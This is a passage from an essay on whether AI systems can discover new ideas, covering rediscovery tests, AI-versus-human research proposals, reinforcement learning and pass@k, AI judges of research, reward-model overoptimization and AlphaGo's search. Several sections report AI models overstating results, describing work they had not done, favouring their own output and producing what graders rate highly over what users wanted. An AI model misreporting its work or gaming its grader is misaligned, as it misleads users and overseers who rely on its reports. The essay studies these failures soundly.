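These failures are weak evidence for a barrier, because the models perform poorly at everything. In April 2026 Levine and colleagues were still training a model at the level of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, and nobody expects GPT-3 to produce new theories of physics. Scanning errors also make the models learn less efficiently. A model trained on old books transcribed by ordinary software learned only 30 per cent as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions of the same books, though simple cleaning raised this to 70 per cent. The results on programming also improved slowly but steadily as the models grew.

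A success would also be hard to interpret, because later facts leak into the training text through misdated documents and modern introductions to old books. The model whose training text was supposed to stop at 1930 contained information about the United Nations and the division of Germany. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) measures leakage with questions about 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. A correct answer about an event after the cutoff suggests leakage. Leakage can make a model look more inventive than it is but can't explain a failure, so it will matter more as the models improve.

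### Recognising an answer

The same problem affects tests of ordinary models, because their training data includes how famous discoveries turned out. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) gave an open-weight model with 20 billion parameters pairs of competing explanations and asked which one reinterpreted the evidence. One pair compared Einstein's account of moving bodies with Lorentz's, which relied on an invisible substance called the aether. The test used three historical cases and two invented ones. The model chose correctly 87 per cent of the time with the usual names, but only 48 per cent of the time when the researchers replaced every name with a meaningless one, which is no better than chance.

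Relativity was the exception, which the model got right every time even without names, because the formula contains the factor 1/√(1 − v²), recognisable from the algebra alone. The model also scored 83 per cent on the invented cases when they had names, although it couldn't have read about them. So the names may have helped by carrying meaning as well as by triggering memories. A person might also struggle with a physics problem in which "mass" and "speed" were replaced with nonsense words.

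Researchers can avoid famous answers by inventing worlds in which nobody has made any discoveries, as *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) does. They can also train a model directly on measurements. 张 describes an experiment in which Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT and his colleagues gave a model data from many simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's laws. The model learned something about the orbits but didn't find the law of gravity. It produced a different, incorrect law for each system.

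This supports the view that good predictions don't require a good theory, but it doesn't show a general limit on machines. Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, trained a different kind of system on about 30 years of real data on the Sun, planets and larger moons. They built in Newton's second and third laws of motion, then searched for a short formula that fitted what the system had learned. The method recovered Newton's formula for gravity and good estimates of the masses. It had a much better search prior, much of which came from Newton.

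### Research ideas before and after people try them

Other experiments ask experts to compare new ideas from AI and from people. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si, Yang and Hashimoto recruited more than 100 researchers who study language models. Forty-nine wrote a research proposal each, and 79 reviewed proposals without knowing whether a person or an AI had produced them. All the proposals were edited into the same style. On a scale of 1 to 10, the AI proposals averaged 5.6 for novelty and the human ones 4.8. Reviewers rated the AI proposals slightly less feasible, but that difference was too small to be reliable.

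The human proposals may not have been the researchers' best work. Most of the writers came up with their idea on the spot, and on average they ranked it only around the middle of all their past ideas. Reviewers can also mistake something unfamiliar for something new. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts to look for hidden sources in 50 AI-written research documents. The experts found that 24 per cent of the documents paraphrased existing work or borrowed heavily from it.

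Si, Hashimoto and Yang followed up in *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025) by having people carry out the ideas. They randomly assigned each of 43 researchers an idea from either a human or an AI. Each researcher spent more than 100 hours on the idea and wrote a short paper, which other experts reviewed without knowing where the idea had come from. Scores for novelty, excitement, expected effectiveness and overall quality fell significantly more for the AI ideas than for the human ones. The overall score fell by nearly two points for the AI ideas and by less than one for the human ideas. The AI ideas lost their earlier lead, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures.

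Reviewers who see only a proposal have to guess how the project will turn out, and they seem to have guessed too generously for the AI ideas. Once they had a paper, they also noticed missing comparisons, weak experiments and costs that weren't apparent from the proposal. In the formula for choosing among many ideas, this means the correlation between reviewers' scores and quality was lower than people had realised.

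The AI ideas came from a 2024 model, so the study can't show how a current model would do. It still shows that a good score for an untested idea is weak evidence that the idea is good.

### Many models with the same ideas

Si, Yang and Hashimoto also found that the model often repeated itself while producing the AI proposals. Of the 4,000 ideas it generated on each topic, all but about 200 were near-duplicates.

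If the quality of all 4,000 ideas had been drawn independently from a bell curve, the best would have been about 3.6 standard deviations above average. The best of 200 would be about 2.7 above, which is worse but not disastrous. Repetition does more harm when a model keeps producing similar ideas and the best ideas are very different, because further attempts add almost nothing.

Different models also tend to give similar answers. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 26,000 real requests that have many good answers. When they asked 25 models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each, nearly all the answers compared time to a river or, less often, a weaver. Competing companies made the models but trained them on similar text, and developers often train one model on the output of another.

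This matters for the suggestion that a large group of AIs could overcome the limits of its members. A group of people benefits because its members know and try different things. Genewein and colleagues treat it as an open question how far a group of copies of one AI can benefit in the same way, even with different instructions.

People who use AI may also produce work that is more alike. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024), about 300 people wrote very short stories, some with ideas from a language model. Readers rated the stories with AI ideas as better on average, especially when the writer was less creative, but these stories were more similar to one another.

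These results mean that running more copies of a model is a poor substitute for a better way of generating ideas. They don't prove that models can't produce unfamiliar ideas. Developers mostly train chat models to give answers that people like, and a river is a good metaphor for time. Someone who wants variety can ask for it, or reward a system for doing something new, as Stanley and Lehman did with their robots.

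### Whether practice adds abilities

Genewein and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning might help AI get past the barrier. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many problems and a program rewards it for correct answers. This training has made models much better at mathematics and programming, but researchers disagree about how. It may teach models to solve problems they couldn't solve before, or it may only make them more likely to produce solutions they already produced occasionally.

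To tell these apart, researchers use a measure called pass@k, which is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct, averaged over many problems. They estimate it by generating n answers to a problem, where n is at least k, and counting the c correct ones. Then

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The fraction is the probability that k answers picked at random are all wrong. If 2 answers out of 10 are correct and k is 3, it is 56/120, so pass@3 is about 0.53.

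Suppose a test has 100 problems. Before reinforcement learning, a model has a 10 per cent chance of solving each of 80 problems and never solves the other 20. Afterwards, it has a 90 per cent chance of solving each of 50 problems and never solves the other 50.

| Attempts per problem (k) | Pass@k before training | Pass@k after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 45% |
| 5 | 33% | 50% |
| 10 | 52% | 50% |
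| 50 | 80% | 50% |

The trained model is far better on the first attempt, but the original model overtakes it at the tenth. Training made the model reliable on some problems, but it no longer uses the approaches that occasionally solved others.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems when allowed only a few attempts at each, but the original models solved more when allowed tens or hundreds. With enough attempts, the original models could solve nearly every problem that the trained models could. By contrast, models did learn to solve new problems when trained on a stronger model's written solutions. Yue and colleagues concluded that current reinforcement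 learning mostly narrows a model's search to reasoning paths it could already produce.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) object that a model can get the right answer by luck or bad reasoning. Every answer in the American AIME mathematics competition is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,000 random guesses have a 63 per cent chance of including the right one. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, they counted an attempt as correct only if another model judged its reasoning to be correct too. On AIME problems, the trained model stayed ahead of the original even when both had many attempts. Lucky guesses probably don't explain all of Yue and colleagues' result, though, because they checked some of the hardest problems by hand and found that the original models usually had at least one sound solution. Programming problems are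 also very hard to solve by luck.

Other researchers think the training was too short or the problems unsuitable. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *ProRL*, trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide range of tasks. It learned to solve some logic puzzles that the original model failed on every attempt. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, found a similar effect with families of programming problems that the original model never solved. They first rewarded partly correct programs, because a model that solves no problems would never earn the full reward. After a long period with almost no success, the model's success rate jumped to nearly perfect.

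In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) made sure that the skill was new by inventing functions that rearrange strings of letters and giving them meaningless names, so no text on the internet could have described them. The model first learned what each function did. Reinforcement learning on problems that combined two functions then taught it to handle longer combinations that it hadn't practised, but training it to copy correct solutions to the same problems did not.

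Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) offer a way to reconcile these findings in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*. They trained small models on artificial problems, which let them control everything the models had seen. Reinforcement learning added new abilities when the problems were slightly too hard for the model and its earlier training had left room for improvement. It added little when the problems were already easy or far too hard. Models could transfer a skill to a new setting only if they had already seen at least a little of that setting.

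The disagreement is partly about how many attempts to allow. A language model gives every possible text a nonzero probability, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually solve every problem that has a written answer, as Levin's search does. The claim that the original model could already solve a problem therefore means little without a limit on the number of attempts, k. If training raises the chance of finding a proof from one in a million to one in two, it improves the search prior by about 19 bits, even if the original model could have written everything the trained model writes.

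Reinforcement learning seems able to add abilities, at least by combining simpler ones. But every new ability in these experiments was a new way of using parts that the model already had or that researchers had just taught it. Lerchner could accept these results and still say that no model had formed a basic new concept.

### Asking AI to invent a method

Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, suggested in 2025 that researchers could test a model on a recent discovery it didn't know about. This avoids having to train a model on old books. The research group Epoch AI ran a test of this kind, published in October 2026 as *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* The group asked two models to invent an AI training method that was as good as one people had recently developed, which the models had never seen.

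GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had thousands of dollars to spend on experiments, but both failed. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both models also overstated their results in their reports.

Epoch AI then tried two newer models that already had information about the human method. They did better but still didn't fully solve the task. Since they didn't have to come up with the method, some of the difficulty must be in making it work, which may also be part of why the first two models failed.

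Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents two research questions from human research that had not yet been published. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. Two questions are very few, and researchers may favour their own approach. Still, one would expect this result if agents are better at carrying out research than at deciding what would make it worthwhile.

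AI did much better in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), by Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues. AI agents at Anthropic looked for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), in small open models. They reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

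The Anthropic study had a measure for each kind of bad behaviour, so the agents could tell whether a change had helped. Kirgis and colleagues' agents had no measure of whether an answer was interesting or convincing. Epoch AI's task did have a clear goal, which shows that a clear goal isn't enough.

The cost of a trial probably also matters. Testing a change on a small model is cheap, but testing a new training method can take a lot of computing. With $10,000, a researcher could run 10 trials at $1,000 each or 10,000 trials at $1 each. If the quality of the methods follows a bell curve and the tests are accurate, the best of 10 will be about 1.5 standard deviations above average and the best of 10,000 about 3.9. A researcher whose ideas are worse on average can therefore still find a better method if each trial costs much less.

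The human competition also differed between the two tests. The 28 researchers were experienced, but the method in Epoch AI's test had already stood out from the field's other attempts. If it was the best of 1,000 attempts, it would be about 3.2 standard deviations above the average, while the best of 28 would be only about 2 above. The same AI could therefore beat a typical group of experts and lose to the best recent idea in their field.

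These results fit the view that AI is already very good at finding ideas when it can try many and measure each one. It can do this in much of programming, engineering and mathematics, and it has proved major mathematical conjectures. The results don't show that the agents used concepts that people lack, but the agents didn't need such concepts to win.

### Ideas that a judge would miss

*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) describes human concepts and machine concepts as two overlapping sets, so machines may have some concepts that humans lack. The paper also warns that researchers are biased towards seeing human-like concepts when they look inside a model, so they could easily overlook concepts that only machines have.

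The same bias could affect any experiment in which people score ideas. If an AI proposed something that relied on a concept no reviewer had, the reviewers would probably find it confusing and give it a low mark. They couldn't tell it from the many confusing proposals that are bad. Blind review wouldn't help, because the idea itself would confuse them, regardless of who wrote it.

Tests of rediscovery are even more restricted. The answer to the Einstein test is already known, so passing it would show that a machine can make a discovery that a human has already made. A model that developed an equally accurate theory in unfamiliar terms might fail unless the examiners worked out its predictions and compared them with observations.

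Unfamiliar ideas have a better chance when they are judged by a measured result. If a training method makes a model less deceptive, it gets credit whether or not anyone understands why it works. People still choose what to measure, so they could miss an idea that is valuable in a way they hadn't considered. But they could also find a method that keeps working on new models and that experts can't explain after years of study. Such a method would be a good place to look for a concept that humans lack, although experts might be unable to explain it just because the explanation is very long.

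## Experiments on whether AI systems can tell good ideas from bad

A machine that produces a few excellent ideas among thousands of poor ones is useful only if something can pick out the excellent ones. Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for helping to found reinforcement learning, argued in a 2026 talk called "AI Creativity and Discovery" that ordinary generative AI can't do this for itself and therefore can't discover anything.

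### Sutton's argument

Sutton divides discovery into variation, evaluation and selective retention, much as Campbell did. According to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*, he thinks a model that learns by imitating examples supplies only variation. In his view, what is good in its output usually comes from the examples, and the model can't tell whether its truly new output is any good. Sutton illustrates this with an old joke about a research paper whose good parts aren't novel and whose novel parts aren't good. He says a new idea "flickers away and is lost" if nobody recognises its value.

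The evaluation can come from outside the model. It can come from a proof checker, a test that a program has to pass, a reward in a simulated world, or a person who asks an image generator for twenty pictures and keeps the best one. Sutton therefore credits several AI systems with true discovery, including AlphaGo, the mathematics system AlphaProof, the programming agent Claude Code and AlphaFold. AlphaFold is an awkward example because it learned mostly by imitating known protein structures, though it also estimates how reliable each part of its prediction is.

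Claude Code poses a different problem for Sutton's argument, because it runs on a large language model. The Context's *Sutton Says Supervised Generative AI Can't Discover. Half of That Holds* (2026) accepts that discovery needs evaluation but argues that Sutton's own examples contradict his verdict on language models. Developers now train most leading models with reinforcement learning, and the models test and abandon approaches in long drafts before they answer. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a model it had rewarded mainly for correct final answers. The model's score on the AIME mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71 per cent, and it began to stop and recheck its steps although nobody had shown it how.

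Before this kind of training became common, self-criticism could make answers worse. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to review its own answers to school mathematics problems without telling it which were wrong. After two rounds, its score fell from 95.5 to 89 per cent. Training has since helped a lot in mathematics, where a program can check the answers. Sutton's argument is therefore right about systems that only imitate and never test anything, but few of the best systems still work that way. It is harder to say how well they judge ideas that no program can check.

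### Agreeing with experts

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI systems can tell good proposals for AI safety research from bad ones. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 research questions. Ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, with four researchers for each question. The researchers first scored alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

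At first, the researchers hardly agreed. When one preferred a proposal, the others' scores supported that preference only 53 per cent of the time. Discussion alone didn't help, but agreement rose to 68 per cent for judgements that a researcher was strongly confident in afterwards. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points, and limited how often any one proposal could appear. For the remaining 92 pairs, they estimate that a human expert would agree with the recorded preference 77 per cent of the time.

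The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed on 60 per cent of the pairs. The others ranged down to about 41 per cent, and none did clearly better than chance. Baig and colleagues report that Fable 5 agreed on only 48 per cent when it reasoned briefly, so thinking for longer seems to have helped it. Swapping the order of two proposals could shift a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points.

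Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question it was written for, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 scored 69 per cent on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, so it must have been right on only about 4 of the other 18. That looks more like a specific bias than a general lack of judgement. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, models improved by 17 points on those 18 pairs.

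Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the best models on general tests of agents. With only 92 pairs, each model's score could be off by about 10 percentage points either way, so the ranking is uncertain.

A reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the researchers nor the models had much chance to think. The researchers had about ten minutes for each proposal, including discussion, and the models wrote little and couldn't search the web. More time might help both, though it's unclear which would gain more.

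In *IdeaTaste* (2026), six models read the literature up to 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals, which the researchers compared with what people in four fields published in 2026. The models chose the right tasks and methods but rarely arrived at the specific approaches that people pursued. Experts who didn't know where each idea came from marked the AI proposals down most on expected success. Proposals that resembled no human paper did worst, which *IdeaTaste* takes as a sign that they were weak ideas and not missed opportunities. This is plausible, but reviewers are also likely to mark an idea down for being unfamiliar. The comparison also favored the human ideas, because all of them had survived long enough to become papers.

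People who work with these systems every day have similar complaints. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports that some researchers at OpenAI said its agents lack "research taste" and that people need to review the agents' work closely before running it at a larger scale. Another researcher had no confidence that humans would keep their lead in ideas for long. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October, so they have quickly become better at carrying out research, whether or not their taste has improved.

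### Predicting what happened

Models look much better when tested on predicting experimental results. For a benchmark called BrainBench, Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) took summaries of neuroscience papers and made a second version of each with different results. For example, a brain region might become more active in one version and less active in the other. The 171 neuroscientists who took part picked the real version 63 per cent of the time, and the language models averaged 81 per cent.

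The models didn't have to explain their choice. Luo and colleagues simply measured which version each model found less surprising. The measure is called perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ),

where N is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to token i after reading everything before it. If a model gives three words probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.4, their perplexity is about 2.9. If the last word is one it expected less, with a probability of 0.1, the perplexity is about 4.6, and the first version wins.

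This is evidence against the strongest form of Sutton's claim. A model that has only learned to imitate scientific writing also contains a way to evaluate scientific results, because it assigns some results a higher probability than others. Sutton could reply that the model doesn't compare results by itself and that Luo and colleagues had to set up the comparison, but adding such a comparison to a system is easy.

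Models may also reach these verdicts in a way quite unlike human reading. Luo and two colleagues later trained small models on neuroscience papers with all the text reversed, letter by letter, and these models also beat the human experts on BrainBench. The models were still finding patterns in what people had written, though.

BrainBench tests recognition, since the model is shown the right result. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), Wen, Si and colleagues set a task closer to the one researchers face. They gave a model pairs of ideas for the same goal, such as two ways of getting round a chatbot's safety training, and asked which would score better on a set of benchmarks. The correct answers came from papers published after the model's training data ended.

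Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs of research ideas and let it look up related papers. It picked the better idea in 64.4 per cent of pairs about language processing, compared with 48.9 per cent for experts. On the full set of 1,585 pairs from several fields, it was right 77 per cent of the time. Because published papers mostly report ideas that worked, they also tested it on unpublished ideas, including some generated by an AI, and it was right 63.6 per cent of the time.

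A score on pairs can be turned into the correlation r used earlier for choosing among many ideas. If quality and the judge's scores follow a joint bell curve, the probability P of ranking a random pair correctly is

P = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π.

A judge who is right 64.4 per cent of the time therefore has an r of about 0.44, and the experts' r was about zero. Out of 100 ideas, the one the model ranked highest would be about 1.1 standard deviations above average, while the experts' top choice would be about average. These figures are only rough because the pairs weren't random.

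OpenAI's o3 is a stronger reasoner than GPT-4.1, but it did no better than guessing on the same task, even when it could look up papers. GPT-4.1 did better because it had been trained on 6,000 example pairs. Similarly, in management research, eleven leading models sorted research pitches into four levels of quality with an average accuracy of 31 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Models trained on journals' past decisions did much better. Good judgement of research seems to depend heavily on having seen the outcomes of many earlier cases, and a researcher sees far fewer than 6,000 in a career. If so, the machine's advantage is mostly experience, and a person who could study all 6,000 pairs might catch up.

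### Why a good judge can disagree with experts

Wen and colleagues count a verdict as right when it matches the outcome of an experiment, while TASTE counts it as right when it matches expert opinion. A judge can do well by one criterion and badly by the other, so the two sets of results can both be true even though they seem to conflict.

Suppose experts predict outcomes correctly 48.9 per cent of the time, a model does so 64.4 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens in

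0.644 × 0.489 + 0.356 × 0.511 ≈ 0.50

of cases. On a test like TASTE, this model would score no better than chance despite being the better judge. Even a perfect predictor would agree with the experts only 48.9 per cent of the time. Low agreement is strong evidence of poor judgement only if there is some reason to trust the experts, and the experiment in which researchers carried out proposals from humans and AI found that reviewers had been too optimistic about the AI ones.

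But outcomes can't replace expert opinion altogether. Wen and colleagues' model predicts which idea will do better on a benchmark, but not whether the benchmark is worth improving on. Safety researchers also care about risks from AI systems that don't exist yet, so it could be years before anyone knows whether a proposal was good. TASTE covers the importance of a question as well as the chance of answering it, and it would be most useful to know whether we can trust a model's judgement of importance.

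Some researchers have used citations as a compromise between expert opinion and real outcomes. Citations are a real outcome, but they partly reflect what other researchers found interesting. *TastyBench* asked models to predict how quickly papers would collect citations. The models did badly, but the paper suggests that the measure may be flawed.

### Finding mistakes in expert work

When a question has a definite answer, models can already correct experts. *GPT-6 Astra 做未公開物理題 50 題答對 49 題兼挑出人手答案錯處* (unwire.hk, 2026) describes a test of 50 unpublished theoretical physics problems, each of which would take a top researcher about a day. Suvrat Raju of the International Centre for Theoretical Sciences in Bangalore and a colleague collected the problems from other physicists.

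The organisers first thought that GPT-6 Astra had solved nearly 90 per cent of the problems. To find out where it had gone wrong, they gave it the human solutions to compare with its own. It found subtle errors in several of the human solutions, and after checking, the organisers raised its score to 49 out of 50. Andreas Karch of the University of Texas at Austin, who wrote one of the faulty solutions, now has the model check one of his old papers every day. He says it raises objections to almost all of them, but he doesn't say how many of the objections are right.

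The model in this case was a better evaluator than the people who set the test, but it didn't need a new criterion. The physicists accepted its corrections because they could follow the calculations. *GPT-6-Astra решила 49 из 50 задач по теоретической физике* (2026) adds that models are still better at solving problems with checkable answers than at choosing an important problem or judging when to change direction.

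### Models as judges of their own work

A system that makes discoveries by itself must also judge its own ideas fairly, but models tend to judge theirs too generously. Epoch AI has tested models on tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. Its staff grade the results by hand and, according to Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) in *We tried to automate Epoch*, apply the standard they expect of human work. In the October round, the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 per cent.

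Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models in the November round met that standard on any task. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which top Epoch AI's index of benchmarks. The models tended to stick with their first attempt and struggled to pick out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work. Epoch AI's staff judged which work was better, and they might favour their own way of doing things. Still, a model that overrates its first attempt has little reason to make a second, so poor evaluation can also waste its ability to generate ideas.

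In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found that language models often rated their own summaries above those written by other models and people when human readers saw no difference. Models that were better at recognising their own writing favoured it more, and training models to recognise their own writing better also increased the preference.

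Studies that use a model as the judge are harder to interpret. Inc. Russia reports that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University gave nine AI systems 15 open scientific problems, chosen by specialists at US national laboratories. GPT-6 Astra judged the 135 resulting papers and found breaches of scientific honesty in about 114 of them. Most of the breaches were descriptions of work that the systems hadn't done, and weak self-checking was among the most common faults. GPT-6 Astra had also written 11 of the 21 papers that it passed as honest.

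The result may be fair, since the model is very capable, but a rival model might have ranked the papers differently. Human scientists who reviewed the judge's verdicts always agreed with them on the direction of the research, but only about two-thirds of the time on scientific quality. The systems that worked longest also did poorly, which suggests that extra time doesn't help much when a system can't detect the flaws in its work.

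A generator can also learn which outputs its judge favors. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. The Center for AI Safety found something similar in freelance design jobs completed by models. In one job, GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was crude and unfinished. The Center's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* concludes that human judges are still necessary, even though it describes an AI judge that opens the files and inspects them as a client would.

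### When more attempts stop helping

If a judge makes mistakes, producing more candidates eventually stops helping and can make the chosen one worse. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) had a small language model attempt competition mathematics problems up to 10,000 times each. With 100 attempts, at least one was correct for 82.9 per cent of the problems, and with 10,000 this rose to 98.4 per cent. To choose a final answer, the researchers tried taking the most common one and using a second model as a judge. The largest improvement any of these methods got from the extra 9,900 attempts was from 40.5 to 41.4 per cent of problems answered correctly.

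In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to choose among solutions to school mathematics problems. Results improved up to about 400 solutions per problem and then got worse, because a larger set was more likely to contain a wrong solution that fooled the model.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) worked out a formula for this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Asking people to score enough answers would have cost too much, so they let one large model define true quality and trained other models to imitate its scores. The imitators then served as imperfect judges. For the best of n answers according to such a judge, the gain in true quality was close to

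gain = d × (α − β × d), where d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

Here d measures how strongly the judge has selected, and α and β are constants that depend on the judge. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gain goes up and then down:

| Answers to choose from | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 1.16 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.02 |

The judge's own scores kept rising throughout, so a system that used only those scores could not detect the decline. Larger judges with more training data performed better and were harder to exploit. Under the bell-curve formula for choosing among many ideas, extra candidates never make the choice worse on average, so these judges' errors must have been of a more harmful kind than the formula assumes.

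A judge that only passes or fails each candidate sets a different limit. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *Inference Scaling fLaws*, studied models that keep writing programs until one passes a set of tests. If a share p of the programs are correct and all of these pass, and a share f of the faulty ones also pass, the chance that an accepted program is correct is

p / (p + (1 − p) × f).

Suppose a weak model writes a correct program 20 per cent of the time, and a tenth of its faulty programs pass the tests. However many times the model tries, a program that passes will be correct only about 71 per cent of the time. The weak model therefore can't match a stronger one that is right 80 per cent of the time on its first attempt. In experiments, weaker models also wrote more faulty programs that passed, which lowers the limit further.

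Researchers who let agents search against a benchmark face the same danger. The agents that reduced bad behaviour in small models worked this way. Anthropic describes them as improving their benchmark scores over many rounds, with about 30 minutes of training for each attempt. Researchers usually guard against the danger by testing the winning method on new cases not used in the search. This works as long as the new cases don't miss the same problems the benchmark misses.

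### Ideas waiting for a test

Even a mediocre judge is useful when people have more ideas than they can test. Suppose a laboratory has 100 hypotheses whose quality follows a bell curve, and it can test only 10. If it picks 10 at random and tests them accurately, the best will be about 1.5 standard deviations above average. If the 10 are instead picked by a judge whose scores correlate with quality at r = 0.44, like the one Wen and colleagues trained, the best will be about 2.2 above. Testing all 100 would give about 2.5 but require ten times as many tests.

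## What superhuman play in board games shows

A computer can play a board game to the end in seconds. The rules determine who has won, and winning is always the final criterion, so a program can try millions of ideas and learn how each one turned out. In chess and Go, programs that learn this way find better moves than any human and usually judge positions more accurately too.

### How AlphaGo chooses a move

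In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines and try to surround territory. There are about 250 legal moves per turn and about 150 turns in a game, so playing out every possibility would mean examining about 250^150, or 10^360, games. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how AlphaGo avoids this with two neural networks. The policy network does most of the generation, by giving each legal move a probability so that the program can concentrate on a few candidates. The value network does most of the evaluation. It estimates who will win from a given position, so the program doesn't have to play every line to the end.

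Silver and colleagues first trained a policy network on 30 million positions from human games, until it could predict the next human move 57 per cent of the time. They then had a copy play against earlier versions of itself, and adjusted the copy to make winning moves more likely. The copy beat the original in more than 80 per cent of games. Finally, they had the copy play itself millions of times, took one position from each game, and trained the value network to predict the winner from that position.

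During a match, AlphaGo combines the networks in a tree search, which repeats these steps many times:

1. From the current position, follow the move with the highest Q + u. Do the same for the opponent's reply, and so on, until reaching a position that the search hasn't expanded yet. Q is the average evaluation of the positions found beyond a move so far. The bonus u is proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the policy network's probability for the move and N is the number of times the search has tried it.
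2. Evaluate the new position by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of one fast, crude playout to the end of the game.
3. Update Q and N for every move along the path.

Suppose a move's score is its average evaluation plus a bonus of P/(1 + N), where P is the move's probability and N is the number of times the search has tried it. Move A has an average evaluation of 0.50, a probability of 0.40 and 19 tries, so it scores 0.50 + 0.40/20 = 0.52. Move B has an evaluation of 0.48, a probability of 0.10 and one try, so it scores 0.48 + 0.10/2 = 0.53 and gets the next try. B's bonus shrinks each time the search tries it, so if its evaluation stays below A's, the search goes back to A. When the search ends, AlphaGo plays the move it has tried most often.

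AlphaGo played better when its search used a policy network trained only on human games than when it used a stronger copy trained further through self-play. Silver and colleagues think this is because people consider a varied set of promising moves, while the copy had learned to concentrate on a single best one. A network that plays better on its own therefore doesn't necessarily suggest a better set of moves for a search to examine.

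### Learning without human games

AlphaGo's successor AlphaZero learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi from their rules alone. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave it one network that outputs both a probability p for each move and an expected result v. The network starts out random and plays against itself, using tree search to choose its moves. After each game, training adjusts the network to reduce

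loss = (z − v)² − Σ π log p,

plus a small penalty for large weights. Here z is the final result (1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss), π is the share of the search's tries that went to each move, and the sum runs over the legal moves.

The first term improves evaluation. If the network predicted 0.2 and the player lost, the error is (−1 − 0.2)² = 1.44, so training lowers its estimate for similar positions. The second term improves generation. If the network gave a move a probability of 10 per cent but the search spent 60 per cent of its tries on it, training raises the probability. The network therefore learns to propose immediately the moves that previously took a long search to find, and the next search starts from better proposals.

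After four hours of training, AlphaZero was stronger than Stockfish, a leading chess program. The fully trained version played Stockfish 100 times, winning 28 games and drawing the rest. AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions a second and Stockfish examined 70 million, almost 900 times as many. AlphaZero made up for this with better judgement, but it did much more calculation on each position, so it didn't necessarily use less computing power. It was also still much faster than people, since it could examine nearly five million positions in a one-minute move.

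### Standards that nobody programmed

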